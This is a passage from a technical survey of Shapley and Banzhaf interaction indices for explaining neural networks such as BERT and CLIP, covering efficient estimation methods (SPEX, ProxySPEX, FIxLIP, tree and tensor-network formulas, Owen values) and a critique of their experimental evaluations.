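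Under Shapley weights, no single distribution of masks works this way. For one to give the Shapley value of input i, the masks that contain i would have to be equally likely to have any size from 1 to n. Since a mask of size s contains i with probability s/n, the total probability of masks of size s would have to be proportional to 1/s. The same argument for masks without i shows that this probability would have to be proportional to 1/(n − s). No distribution can meet both conditions when there are three or more inputs.

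Wang and Jia prove a more general version of this and conclude that the shortcut is unique to the Banzhaf value. Their conclusion is slightly too strong, because masking each input independently with any fixed probability p also works and gives the weighted Banzhaf value.

One can still reuse masks for Shapley scores by weighting each output according to the mask's size, but if the masks come from fair coin tosses, these weights can become enormous. With 98 other inputs, the empty context has a Shapley weight of 1/99 but a probability of 1/2⁹⁸, so its output would have to be multiplied by about 3 × 10²⁷. Wang and Jia point out that such large factors make the calculation unstable.

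The Shapley interaction index is the average of the weighted Banzhaf interaction over p, so it seems better to estimate it by drawing a batch of masks at each of several values of p, reusing every mask for all pairs within its batch, and averaging the results. The batches with p near 0 or 1 will be the noisiest.

### Noise in the outputs

So far, the only source of error has been the choice of masks. The outputs can also be noisy, for example when missing inputs are filled in with random draws from a dataset.

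Wang and Jia study this problem in data valuation, where the players are training examples and the payoff is the accuracy of a model trained on a subset of them. Training is partly random, so the same subset can give different accuracies. They call two examples distinguishable if, at every context size, one adds more on average than the other by at least some fixed amount. The safety margin of a scoring rule is the smallest error in the payoffs that can reverse the order of two distinguishable examples.

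The Banzhaf value has the largest safety margin of all rules that satisfy linearity, dummy and symmetry and that average marginal contributions using weights that depend only on coalition size. For 20 examples, the Shapley value's margin is about 13 times the leave-one-out score's, and the Banzhaf value's is 512 times the leave-one-out score's. An error does the most damage where the weights are largest, and the Banzhaf value avoids large weights by weighting all coalitions equally.

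In an experiment with 20 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Wang and Jia trained with five random seeds and compared the resulting rankings. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.86 for the Banzhaf value, 0.04 for the Shapley value and 0.001 for leave-one-out.

The theorem covers single players, but part of its argument also applies to pairs. If every output has an independent error of the same size, the error in an interaction score depends on the sum of the squared context weights. This sum is smallest when the weights are equal, as they are in the Banzhaf index. With 20 inputs, the error in a Shapley interaction score is about 39 times that in a Banzhaf interaction score.

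A smaller error doesn't guarantee a better ranking, because the Banzhaf score may also be much smaller than the Shapley score. In the AND of ten inputs, a pair scores 1/256 under Banzhaf and 1/9 under Shapley. The Shapley score's error is only about three times as large, so its ratio of score to error is about ten times as high. Wang and Jia's condition excludes cases like this by requiring a difference at every context size.

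### Encoding images and captions separately

Independent masking has another advantage for models like CLIP, which process the image and the caption in separate networks called encoders. Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers, and the model's output is the similarity between the two lists. Comparing two lists takes far less computation than producing them.

Baniecki and colleagues therefore draw image masks and text masks separately, encode each masked image and each masked caption once, and compare every image with every caption. For example, 2,048 masked images and 1,024 masked captions require 3,072 encoder runs and give about 2.1 million outputs. They then fit the quadratic to all the outputs. They call this the cross-modal estimator, and the whole method FIxLIP.

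In a test on SigLIP-2, a newer model of the same type, the estimator made model inference over 20 times faster and the whole calculation about 5 times faster. Going by these figures, drawing masks, solving the regression and other steps take about four fifths of the remaining time. Baniecki and colleagues did not optimize those steps and expect they could be faster.

The 2.1 million outputs give less information than the same number of independent outputs would, because each masked image appears in 1,024 of them. Baniecki and colleagues prove that the estimated fitting error is still unbiased. But in the worst case, its variance is as high as it would be with about 680 independent masks.

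The repetition matters most for pairs of image patches. A quadratic in 196 patches has 19,307 coefficients, so an ordinary least-squares fit needs at least 19,307 different image masks to determine them all, however many captions it combines them with. For pairs of a patch and a word, a few hundred image masks and a few dozen text masks can be enough to determine the coefficients. The estimator is therefore best suited to interactions between patches and words, which are the ones that motivate it.

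Baniecki and colleagues write that it is unknown whether the Shapley weights also split into independent parts for image and text. The weights in the definition of the Shapley interaction index don't split this way. If a coalition's weight depends only on its size and is the product of an image part and a text part, each added input must multiply the weight by the same constant. Independent masking meets this condition with the constant p/(1 − p). Shapley weights for individual coalitions fall towards medium sizes and then rise again, so they can't meet it. One could still run the cross-modal estimator at several values of p and average the scores, as in the previous method for Shapley interactions.

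The speed-up depends on separate encoders, because a model that mixes patches and words in its early layers has to be run again for every combination.

### Looking for a few large interactions

Language models often have hundreds or thousands of inputs, too many to fit a term for every pair. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids listing the pairs by assuming that only a few Fourier coefficients are large and that these belong to small sets. Rescaling these coefficients gives the Banzhaf interactions. When the model writes text, *SPEX* uses the average log-probability of the model's original answer as the payoff v(T), which measures how likely that answer remains after masking.

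The masks follow a plan:

1. Choose eight random patterns of inputs and build all 256 masks that result from combining them. Combining two patterns keeps the inputs that appear in exactly one of them.
2. Take the Fourier transform of the 256 outputs. This gives 256 sums, and each of the 2ⁿ Fourier coefficients contributes to exactly one of them. If few coefficients are large, many of the sums contain just one large coefficient.
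3. Flip a chosen group of inputs in all 256 masks, from present to absent or the reverse, and repeat. A coefficient changes sign if the group contains an odd number of members of its set.
4. Use the pattern of sign changes to work out which set each large coefficient belongs to.

Flipping one input at a time would identify the members of a set but would take n extra batches. Kang and colleagues instead flip groups of inputs, which they choose with a BCH code, a type of code that corrects errors in digital transmissions. With 1,000 inputs, about 50 groups are enough to identify any set of up to five inputs. For smaller sets, the code can also correct some of the wrong signs that occur when minor coefficients add noise to a sum.

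The method uses three independent families of masks. After identifying a coefficient in one family, it subtracts that coefficient from the sums in the others, which may expose further coefficients. With 1,000 inputs there are 499,500 pairs, but the method takes about 38,000 model runs in total. It needs only the model's outputs, so it also works for models whose weights are not public.

An earlier method by some of the same researchers looked for large Möbius coefficients but failed in practice because of noise. The Möbius coefficient of ten inputs adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so independent errors of size σ produce an error of 32σ. A Fourier coefficient averages outputs, so it doesn't amplify their errors.

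Using Fourier coefficients also makes some functions easier to find than others. The parity of four inputs has a single large coefficient apart from the constant, so it suits this method well. The AND of ten inputs has only one nonzero Möbius coefficient but 1,024 Fourier coefficients of equal magnitude, many for sets of more than five inputs. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when the coefficients are not sparse.

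Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of model runs by about a factor of ten in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a set of inputs has a large coefficient, its subsets tend to have large ones too. In 20 examples from each of two tasks, they took the sets with the largest coefficients and removed one member at a time. More than 80% of the resulting sets also had coefficients among the largest.

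Decision trees are good at learning functions with this structure because they add one input at a time. Butler and colleagues draw masks by coin tosses, fit an ensemble of trees to the outputs, and compute the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly. They keep only the largest coefficients, and about 200 are enough to match the accuracy of the full ensemble. For 226 inputs, the largest setting they test would use about 14,000 masks, fewer than the number of pairs of inputs. The total time falls by a factor of about 3 for a small language model and 5 for CLIP, less than the reduction in the number of model runs.

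Parity is hard for this method because no single input changes the average output, so a tree that splits on one input at a time has no basis for choosing the right one. SPEX is therefore the better choice for someone who suspects such an interaction, while ProxySPEX is the better choice when model runs take a lot of compute. Thies and colleagues (2026) apply proxy models to both Shapley and Banzhaf interactions.

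### Exact scores for trees and tensor networks

For tree ensembles, the indices have a simple formula. A common method for predicting from incomplete data sends a case down both branches whenever the tree splits on a missing input, and weights each branch by its share of the training data. Each leaf then contributes to v(T) a constant R multiplied by a factor qⱼ for each input j in T that appears on the path to that leaf. This factor is 0 if the case fails the path's conditions on j, and otherwise 1 divided by the share of training data that meets them.

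Under independent masking, the average of a product is the product of the averages. Wettenstein and colleagues use this to write the leaf's weighted Banzhaf interaction as

$$R\prod_{j\in S}(q_j-1)\prod_{j\in M\setminus S}\big(1-p+p\,q_j\big),$$

where M is the set of inputs on the path. If S contains an input outside M, the interaction is 0.

Suppose a path tests four inputs, R = 1, and every qⱼ = 2. A pair's interaction at this leaf is (1 + p)². Its value at p = 1/2 is the Banzhaf score, 2.25, and its average over p from 0 to 1 is the Shapley score, 7/3. Summing a pair's scores over all leaves gives its score for the whole ensemble.

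For sets of size s, the polynomial has degree at most d − s, where d is the largest number of different inputs on any path, so ⌈(d − s + 1)/2⌉ values of p are enough to compute the Shapley interaction exactly. Wettenstein and colleagues find that eight values reach machine precision even for deep trees. On their benchmarks, computing pairwise Shapley interactions on a CPU is 4 to 58 times as fast as with the standard algorithm. A Banzhaf interaction needs only one value of p.

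The formula applies to a neural network only through trees that approximate it, as in ProxySPEX. Those trees take masks as inputs, so "missing" should mean absent from the mask, not averaged over the training data. This simplifies the leaf formula further. Suppose the path to a leaf with value c tests every member of S and requires a inputs outside S to be present and b to be absent. The leaf then contributes ±c·pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ to the interaction of S, with a negative sign if the path requires an odd number of members of S to be absent.

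A tensor network, which stores a large table of coefficients as a chain or tree of small tables, can also imitate the model. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* fits one to the model's behaviour near a given example, in a form that allows each input to be partly present. The method scores a pair i and j by setting all other inputs to the same level t and evaluating the four combinations of i and j being present or absent. Repeating this at n − 1 levels recovers the total joint effect for every context size, and hence the Shapley score.

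With 50 inputs, this takes 196 evaluations of the tensor network, while the Banzhaf score takes four, at t = 1/2. In tests on standard tabular datasets, the method was 25 to 1,000 times faster than a regression method for Shapley interactions at similar accuracy.

These scores are exact for the imitation but not necessarily for the original model. If the two differ by at most ε on every coalition, a pair's score is off by at most 4ε. This bound is useful only if ε is small, and a large model has too many coalitions to check them all. The method is also practical only if the tables stay small, and a network with complicated interactions may need tables that are too large.

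| Method | What makes it fast | Use on neural networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random masks with reuse | Independent masking | Any network |
| Cross-modal estimator | Separate encoders | CLIP and similar models |
| SPEX | Few large Fourier coefficients | Any network, if this holds |
| ProxySPEX | Large interactions accompanied by smaller ones | Any network, if this holds |
| Quadrature-TreeSHAP | Product formula at each leaf | Only through trees that imitate it |
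| Tensor networks | Small tables | Only through a tensor network that imitates it |

### Counting coalitions when unions enter whole

Grouping inputs also reduces computation, because Owen-type scores skip most coalitions. With 16 inputs in four unions of four, the quotient game has only 2⁴ = 16 coalitions, compared with 2¹⁶ = 65,536 for the ungrouped game.

Computing Owen values requires only the coalitions in which at most one union is partly present. When one is, there are four choices for that union, 2⁴ − 2 = 14 ways for it to be partly present, and 2³ = 8 combinations of the other three, which gives 4 · 14 · 8 = 448 coalitions. The quotient game adds the 16 coalitions in which no union is partly present, for a total of 464.

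The Owen-value interaction index uses coalitions in which two unions are partly present. For each of the six pairs of unions, there are 14² = 196 ways for both to be partly present, and the other two unions can each be wholly present or absent, which gives four combinations. This adds 6 · 196 · 4 = 4,704 coalitions.

| Scores for 16 inputs in four unions | Coalitions needed |
| --- | --- |
| Whole unions and their interactions | 16 |
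| Owen values | 464 |
| Owen-value interactions between unions | 5,168 |
| Shapley or Banzhaf interactions | 65,536 |

As the number of inputs increases, the gap between the number of coalitions needed for single scores and for interactions grows quickly. With 100 inputs in ten unions of ten, computing Owen values requires about 5.2 million coalitions, while computing the interactions requires about 12 billion. Using many small unions doesn't help much, because dividing 196 patches into 49 unions of four still leaves 2⁴⁹ coalitions in the quotient game alone.

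When exact calculation takes too much computation, one can estimate the result by sampling. Kotsiopoulos, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling*, treat the case where the payoff is the model's average output when missing inputs are filled in from a dataset. For each sample, they draw a set of other unions, a coalition within the union of the input being explained, and one row of the dataset. They then run the model with and without that input and average the differences over many samples.

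Drawing all three together, called sampling on a product space, avoids averaging over the whole dataset for each coalition. With 10,000 coalitions and 10,000 rows, computing every average would take about 200 million model runs for one input. Joint sampling takes 20,000, and its error is still proportional to one over the square root of the number of samples.

The same approach works for the Owen-value interaction index. One draws a set of other unions and a set of the remaining inputs in the pair's own unions, both with the index's Shapley weights, then draws a row and computes the joint effect from four runs. With Banzhaf weights, coin tosses decide both sets, and each mask can be reused for all pairs between the same two unions. A different pair of unions needs a new batch of masks, so grouping loses some of the reuse that reduces the number of runs for ordinary Banzhaf interactions.

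### Splitting a hierarchy step by step

Exact scores are feasible to compute for more inputs if the unions themselves contain smaller unions. An image, for example, can be divided into halves, then quarters, and so on down to single patches. At each split, the two-player Shapley value divides the credit between the two parts. Every block outside the one being split is either included or left out as a whole.

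With 16 patches and four levels of splits, each patch has one neighbouring block per level, so it has 2⁴ = 16 contexts. All patches together need only 172 different coalitions. In general, a balanced hierarchy of n inputs needs about 2n²/3 coalitions, or about 44,000 for 256 patches.

The Shapley and Banzhaf values are equal here because there are only two players. Each patch's score is the unweighted average of its marginal contributions across contexts, as in the Banzhaf value, and the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅), as in the Shapley value.

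The same outputs also give the interaction between the two parts at every split, and 16 patches have 15 such interactions. An analyst who can run the model only a limited number of times can start with the largest blocks and keep splitting those with the highest scores. This saves many runs, but a block may score close to zero because its members' effects cancel, and the analyst would then never split it.

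These interactions are between blocks, so two patches on opposite sides of the first split have no separate score. Their joint effect is included in the interaction between the two halves of the image. If an object crosses that split, a different hierarchy may describe it better.

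## What tests on real models have found

The early tests used models small enough for exact calculation. In *Feature importance scores and lossless feature pruning using Banzhaf power indices*, Kulynych and Troncoso (2017) trained a neural network on 267 heart scans, each described by 22 yes-or-no features. The network had one hidden layer of 20 neurons and classified 86% of the test cases correctly. The 22 features allow only about 4.2 million possible inputs, so they could compute every score exactly.

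Their score is the share of contexts in which switching a feature on changes the predicted class, in either direction. It ignores signs, so opposite effects can't cancel as they do in the Banzhaf value. Every input of the parity of four would score 1 instead of 0. Unlike in the earlier sections, each coalition is a complete possible scan, with the features in it set to "yes" and the rest to "no", so the scores describe the network as a whole rather than a single prediction.

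The exact scores nearly matched the average size of the network's gradients on the 267 scans, and the gradients take far less computation. Kulynych and Troncoso also tried a version that counts class changes only around the real scans, and it highlighted features that the other methods had ranked lower, so the choice of contexts mattered even for this tiny network. Kulynych and Troncoso did not score any interactions. For larger models, random masks and fitted trees have since replaced the exhaustive calculation.

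### Pairs of words and census data

Patel and colleagues tested the Banzhaf interaction index on pairs of inputs. One of their models was BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, which they trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. For a review that ends by calling the film "not a bad movie", the index gives "not" and "bad" weak individual scores but a strong positive interaction. They compared the index with LIME, a widely used method that can't show this interaction because it scores only individual inputs, using a local linear fit. They report LIME's score for "not" inconsistently, as strongly negative in the introduction and strongly positive in the experiment.

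The same paper uses census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. For one person, a small decision tree gives a probability of 0.15 when given only age and education. Adding that the person is married raises this to 0.67, adding only the capital gain leaves it at 0.15, and adding both raises it to 1. With age and education already given, the joint effect of marriage and capital gain is therefore 1 − 0.67 − 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.33.

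Patel and colleagues then changed the 0.67 in the tree to 0.01, which raised the joint effect to 0.99. The Banzhaf and Shapley interaction scores both rose, as they must when every context has a positive weight. Another measure, which masks the whole pair in the intact input and records the change, stayed the same. This is a fair criticism of that measure, but it doesn't help in choosing between Banzhaf and Shapley.

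Patel and colleagues' merging test does distinguish the two. The census data contain education twice, once as a category and once as a number. In a random forest, they computed the Shapley interaction of each version with marital status, then merged the two versions and computed it again. For one person, the separate scores were −0.032 and 0.123, which add up to 0.091, but the merged score was 0.161. Across the five people they list, the merged score was 1.7 to 4.3 times the sum.

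2-efficiency guarantees that the Banzhaf scores would match exactly, so the experiment is useful for measuring the size of the Shapley discrepancy on a real model. The separate scores are also hard to interpret under either index, because half of the masks keep one version of a person's education and replace the other with a baseline that contradicts it.

### Faith-Shap on short reviews

Tsai and colleagues tested how many model runs it takes to estimate an index. They used 50 film reviews of 15 words each, short enough that they could run BERT on all 32,768 masks and get exact scores. They also used a tree-based model of a bank's marketing data with 17 features. The table gives the number of runs needed to bring the average squared error of the pair scores below 0.001, a typical error of about 0.03.

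| Index | Film reviews | Bank marketing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faith-Shap | 887 | 894 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 2,781 | 7,368 |
| Shapley interaction | 3,960 | 10,422 |

Faith-Shap needs the fewest runs, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the index from the effect of the estimation method. Tsai and colleagues estimated Faith-Shap with a regression that favours small coefficients, and the other two indices by sampling orderings of the inputs. They also used the same threshold for all three, which favours any index with small scores. These experiments don't include a Banzhaf index.

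The individual explanations are easier to judge. In a review that begins "I have never forgot this movie", the words "never" and "forgot" each have a negative score, but their interaction is +0.818. In a negative review, "appalling" and "waste" have an interaction of +0.357, which probably reflects redundancy rather than praise. If either word is enough to make the review negative, adding the second lowers the score by less than it would alone, so their interaction is positive.

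Researchers have since switched to SPEX and ProxySPEX to search for interactions in long texts, where exact scores can't be calculated. They still use regression, which is the basis of a much larger comparison on CLIP.

### Shapley against Banzhaf on CLIP

Baniecki and colleagues compared Shapley and weighted Banzhaf interactions on two versions of CLIP, which divide images into 7 × 7 and 14 × 14 grids of patches. For two of their three measures, they used 1,000 captioned photographs from the MS COCO dataset. They chose the photo-caption pairs that the models rated most similar, so the results may not hold for captions that fit their photographs poorly. They also explained SigLIP and SigLIP-2, but their tables compare the two kinds of interaction only on CLIP.

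The Shapley version appears to be Faith-Shap, not the Shapley interaction index, because Baniecki and colleagues describe it as the alternative that minimizes a variant of their fitting error. The experiment therefore compares two ways of weighting masks in the same quadratic fit.

The comparisons also included several methods that use no random masks. Grad-ECLIP makes heat maps from the network's gradients. XCLIP also uses gradients, but it scores only pairs of a patch and a word, not single inputs, pairs of patches or pairs of words.

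The first measure is a rank correlation. For each photograph, Baniecki and colleagues drew 1,000 new masks that keep each input with probability p, then compared how the network's outputs and the fitted values ranked those masks. They used ranks because gradient methods aren't designed to match the size of the output, but these methods still reached correlations of only about 0.5. Among the fits, each weighted Banzhaf version did best on masks drawn with its own p, and the Shapley version did well on average.

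### The area between the insertion and deletion curves

The second measure asks whether an explanation can find the parts of the input that raise or lower the output most. For each size k, it takes the set of k inputs with the highest fitted value and the set with the lowest, and runs the network on both. The score is the difference between the two true outputs, added up over all sizes:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big(v(M_{\max,k}) - v(M_{\min,k})\big).$$

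For a heat map, M_max,k is the set of k inputs with the highest scores. When an explanation includes interactions, the best set of four inputs may not contain the best set of three, and with many inputs the search for the best set can only be approximate. Baniecki and colleagues build each set by adding one input at a time.

The worked game is small enough to find every set exactly, and the table gives the difference for each size. Size five adds nothing because all five inputs form only one set.

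| Explanation | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single Shapley or Banzhaf values | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 4 |
| Quadratic fit, p = 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 4 |
| Quadratic fit, p = 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Quadratic fit, p = 0.7 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Faith-Shap | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Best possible | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

The single values and the fit at p = 0.3 rank the complete face without the hair lowest among the sets of four, although its output is the highest, which explains the −1. The fit at p = 0.7 gets a perfect score even though its value for the fully masked picture is off by more than 2, because the measure compares only sets of the same size. Faith-Shap loses points at size three because it overrates the set containing one eye, the nose and the mouth.

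On CLIP, the quadratic fits did better than the gradient methods. They found the most important patches and words, and they also found parts whose removal makes the caption match the image better, which the gradient heat maps missed. XCLIP did poorly. Baniecki and colleagues attribute this to the effects it leaves out, which seems right, since one can't predict the output for a set of inputs from the patch–word pairs alone. The quadratic fits did less well on a finer grid of patches.

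### The pointing game

The third measure uses pictures with a known layout. Baniecki and colleagues made each picture by combining four photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The caption names one to four of the objects, for example "banana cat tractor ball". The word "banana" should have positive interactions with the patches from the banana photograph and negative interactions with the other patches. The score is the share of the total absolute interaction that has the expected sign.

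The test used 50 photographs of each of ten objects, in ten combinations of four, which gives 500 pictures for each caption length. The table shows the average score on the smaller CLIP model, with the standard deviation across pictures for the methods that score pairs.

| Explanation | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
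| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Banzhaf values | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| XCLIP | 0.73 ± 0.20 | 0.88 ± 0.08 | 0.89 ± 0.06 | 0.92 ± 0.05 |
| Shapley interactions | 0.83 ± 0.10 | 0.82 ± 0.08 | 0.84 ± 0.06 | 0.86 ± 0.06 |
| Banzhaf interactions, p = 0.3 | 0.78 ± 0.13 | 0.78 ± 0.11 | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 0.81 ± 0.07 |
| Banzhaf interactions, p = 0.5 | 0.81 ± 0.12 | 0.80 ± 0.09 | 0.81 ± 0.07 | 0.83 ± 0.06 |
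| Banzhaf interactions, p = 0.7 | 0.83 ± 0.12 | 0.81 ± 0.08 | 0.83 ± 0.07 | 0.85 ± 0.06 |

The largest gap is between scores for single inputs and scores for pairs. Heat maps fail this test, which Baniecki and colleagues call a sanity check, but they could hardly have passed it. A heat map has one value per patch, which presumably counts the same way for every word, so a positive patch is right for one word and wrong for the rest. With only positive values, the highest possible scores for one to four objects are 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25, and Grad-ECLIP is close to these limits for two or more objects. The result confirms what was already clear without running CLIP, that a single heat map can't show which word goes with which patch.

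Baniecki and colleagues give 0.25 as the score of a random explanation, but that figure also assumes positive values. If the signs were random, half of the total would have the expected sign and the score would be 0.5, which is a better reference point for the interaction methods.

### Does the Shapley or the Banzhaf version win?

On the smaller CLIP, Shapley interactions score slightly higher than Banzhaf interactions at p = 0.5, and about the same as Banzhaf interactions at p = 0.7. The standard deviations, which measure how much individual pictures differ, are several times larger than these gaps. But an average over 500 pictures has a standard error of only about 0.003 to 0.006, so the gaps of 0.02 or 0.03 are probably not chance for these pictures. The pictures cover only ten objects in ten combinations, so it is less clear that the gaps would hold for other objects or combinations.

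They don't hold for the larger CLIP, which saw the same objects on a finer grid.

| Explanation, 14 × 14 grid | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XCLIP | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Shapley interactions | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Banzhaf interactions, p = 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Banzhaf interactions, p = 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
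| Banzhaf interactions, p = 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

On the larger model, the ordinary Banzhaf version beats the Shapley version at every caption length, and p = 0.7 ranks last or close to last. A value of p chosen on the smaller model would therefore have been wrong for the larger one.

Sampling noise may be part of the reason. Baniecki and colleagues gave the two kinds of interaction similar computing time, which let the Banzhaf fits use 2²¹ outputs (about 2.1 million) and the Shapley fits 2¹⁷ (about 131,000). The Banzhaf fits' real advantage is smaller than 16 to 1, because their outputs reuse the same masked pictures and captions. A caption of four one-token words, for example, has only 16 possible masks.

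Noise gives weak pairs random signs, which pulls the pointing-game score towards 0.5. The effect should be larger on the finer grid, where each object covers four times as many patches and each pair tends to have a smaller score. The Shapley version has the fewest outputs. For the Banzhaf versions, the standard error of a pair's score is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), so it is about 19% larger at p = 0.3 and p = 0.7 than at p = 0.5 if the fits leave equally large errors. The ranking on the finer grid is consistent with this. Repeating the test with larger budgets would show whether noise is the cause.

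Redundancy between neighbouring patches could also explain the drop at p = 0.7, because it shrinks the scores most at high p. But it should do the least harm at p = 0.3, which also did worse than p = 0.5.

The experiment gives good evidence that pair scores show something about CLIP that heat maps can't, but no clear reason to prefer either Banzhaf or Shapley weights. The practical reason to use the Banzhaf version is that it samples pictures and captions separately, which makes it feasible to compute so many outputs.

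XCLIP had the highest pointing-game score for two or more objects on both grids but did poorly on the insertion and deletion curves, so the two measures evidently assess different things. For an analyst who only wants to match words with regions, XCLIP may work better than any of the masking methods.

The pointing game also assumes that the network matches words with the right objects. Baniecki and colleagues use it to compare encoders. On the coarser grid, SigLIP-2 scores about 0.9, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 for CLIP, and they conclude that cross-modal interactions can explain SigLIP-2 more faithfully. But CLIP could also score lower because it matches words with objects less accurately, even if its explanations are just as faithful, and the pointing game can't distinguish between these two causes. In the earlier example of the word piece "doll" and the printed word "dollar", an accurate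 explanation has to show a link that a pointing game would count as a mistake.

### Owen values on image regions

Tests of grouped inputs have mostly been about how to choose the groups. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) explains image models with Owen values on a hierarchy of regions. The standard tool for this, the partition explainer in the SHAP library, cuts the image in half along its longer side, then cuts each half, and so on. An object in the middle therefore ends up in several pieces.

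ShapBPT builds its regions from the bottom up. It starts with single pixels and keeps merging the two neighbouring regions with the smallest value of

$$(\text{colour range})^2 \times \text{area} \times \sqrt{\text{perimeter}},$$

where all three quantities refer to the merged region. Regions of similar colour and compact shape merge first, and the area term keeps the hierarchy fairly balanced. To explain a prediction, ShapBPT splits the highest-scoring regions first, up to a budget of 100, 500 or 1,000 model runs.

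Rashid and colleagues compared the two hierarchies using the same budgets and the same formula for the scores, so any difference between their results must come from the grouping. They also included LIME and several gradient methods. The tests covered image classifiers, an object detector, a network that recognizes facial attributes and one that finds defects in hazelnuts. Each experiment used between 274 and 621 images.

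The ShapBPT experiments used two kinds of measure. One tracks the model's output as the highest-scoring pixels are added to an empty picture or removed from the full one, much like the insertion and deletion curves for CLIP. The other measures the overlap between the highest-scoring pixels and a hand-drawn outline of the object. Overall, ShapBPT did better than the standard hierarchy and the other methods, and it beat most of them with just 100 model runs.

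The overlap scores favour colour-based regions when the target is an outline, because these regions tend to follow the edges of objects whatever the network does. This advantage remains even though, as Rashid and colleagues reply, all methods face the same conditions. If a classifier recognized boats by the water around them, a correct explanation would also get a low overlap score.

One of their experiments avoids this problem by replacing the network with a function that returns the share of the object's pixels left in place, so the correct score of every pixel is known. This function adds up the pixels' individual effects, so its exact Shapley, Banzhaf and Owen values are the same. The experiment shows how quickly each hierarchy finds the object, but it can't be used to compare the indices or study interactions.

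In the same study, 20 people ranked four explanations for each of four pictures by how much they helped in understanding the prediction. ShapBPT came first in 51% of the rankings, a gradient method called GradCAM in 33%, LIME in 10% and the standard hierarchy in 6%. People may well prefer maps with clean outlines. The study didn't test whether seeing a map helped them predict the network's behaviour.

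ShapBPT reports no interactions, although the model outputs at each split are enough to calculate the joint effect of the two parts without running the model again. The link-prediction test used the Owen-value interaction index, but on social networks and without a neural network. Neither experiment shows how that index behaves on a neural network's inputs.

### Scoring explanations on masked outputs

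Apart from the pointing game and the object outlines, the main measures for CLIP and ShapBPT compare an explanation with the model's outputs on masked inputs. The explanations are also computed from such outputs, so the test is close to what the methods already optimize. The table shows how this affects a comparison in the worked game. Each row is a quadratic fit, and each column gives its mean squared error on masks drawn with one value of p.

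| Fit | Masks at p = 0.3 | Masks at p = 0.5 | Masks at p = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p = 0.3 | **0.05** | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| p = 0.5 | 0.13 | **0.18** | 0.36 |
| p = 0.7 | 1.20 | 0.43 | **0.18** |
| Faith-Shap | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

Each weighted Banzhaf fit scores best on masks sampled with its own value of p, because it minimizes squared error on those masks. The same pattern on CLIP confirms that the regression worked, but it doesn't show that any value of p gives a better explanation. Rank correlation differs a little from squared error, though not enough to make the test independent of the fitting objective.

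Comparisons across values of p are more informative. On CLIP, the fit at p = 0.7 did much better on masks drawn at 0.3 than the fit at 0.3 did on masks drawn at 0.7. Baniecki and colleagues see this as support for a higher p. The method doesn't guarantee this result, since in the worked game the fit at 0.7 had the larger error, 1.20 against 0.98. The result is therefore a finding about CLIP, and it suggests that the fit at 0.7 is safer when we don't know which masks will matter. It doesn't show that the network processes a photograph with 30% of its patches missing as it would a normal one.

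This is a serious gap, because unfamiliar inputs were the main argument for a higher p. If a network reacts strangely to blank squares, an explanation that reproduces those reactions will score higher than one that leaves them out. The same tests also disadvantage gradient methods, which describe how the output responds to small changes near the intact input. A low correlation on half-masked pictures may mean only that these methods measure something else.

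Even a test on a network with known interactions could not show which index is better unless someone had first decided what the score is for. The worked game is completely known, yet the indices give different scores for the eyes because each correctly averages the same joint effects using its own weights.

If the purpose is to predict the joint effect of removing two patches from the intact picture, one can measure that effect directly for many pairs and check which index predicts it most accurately.
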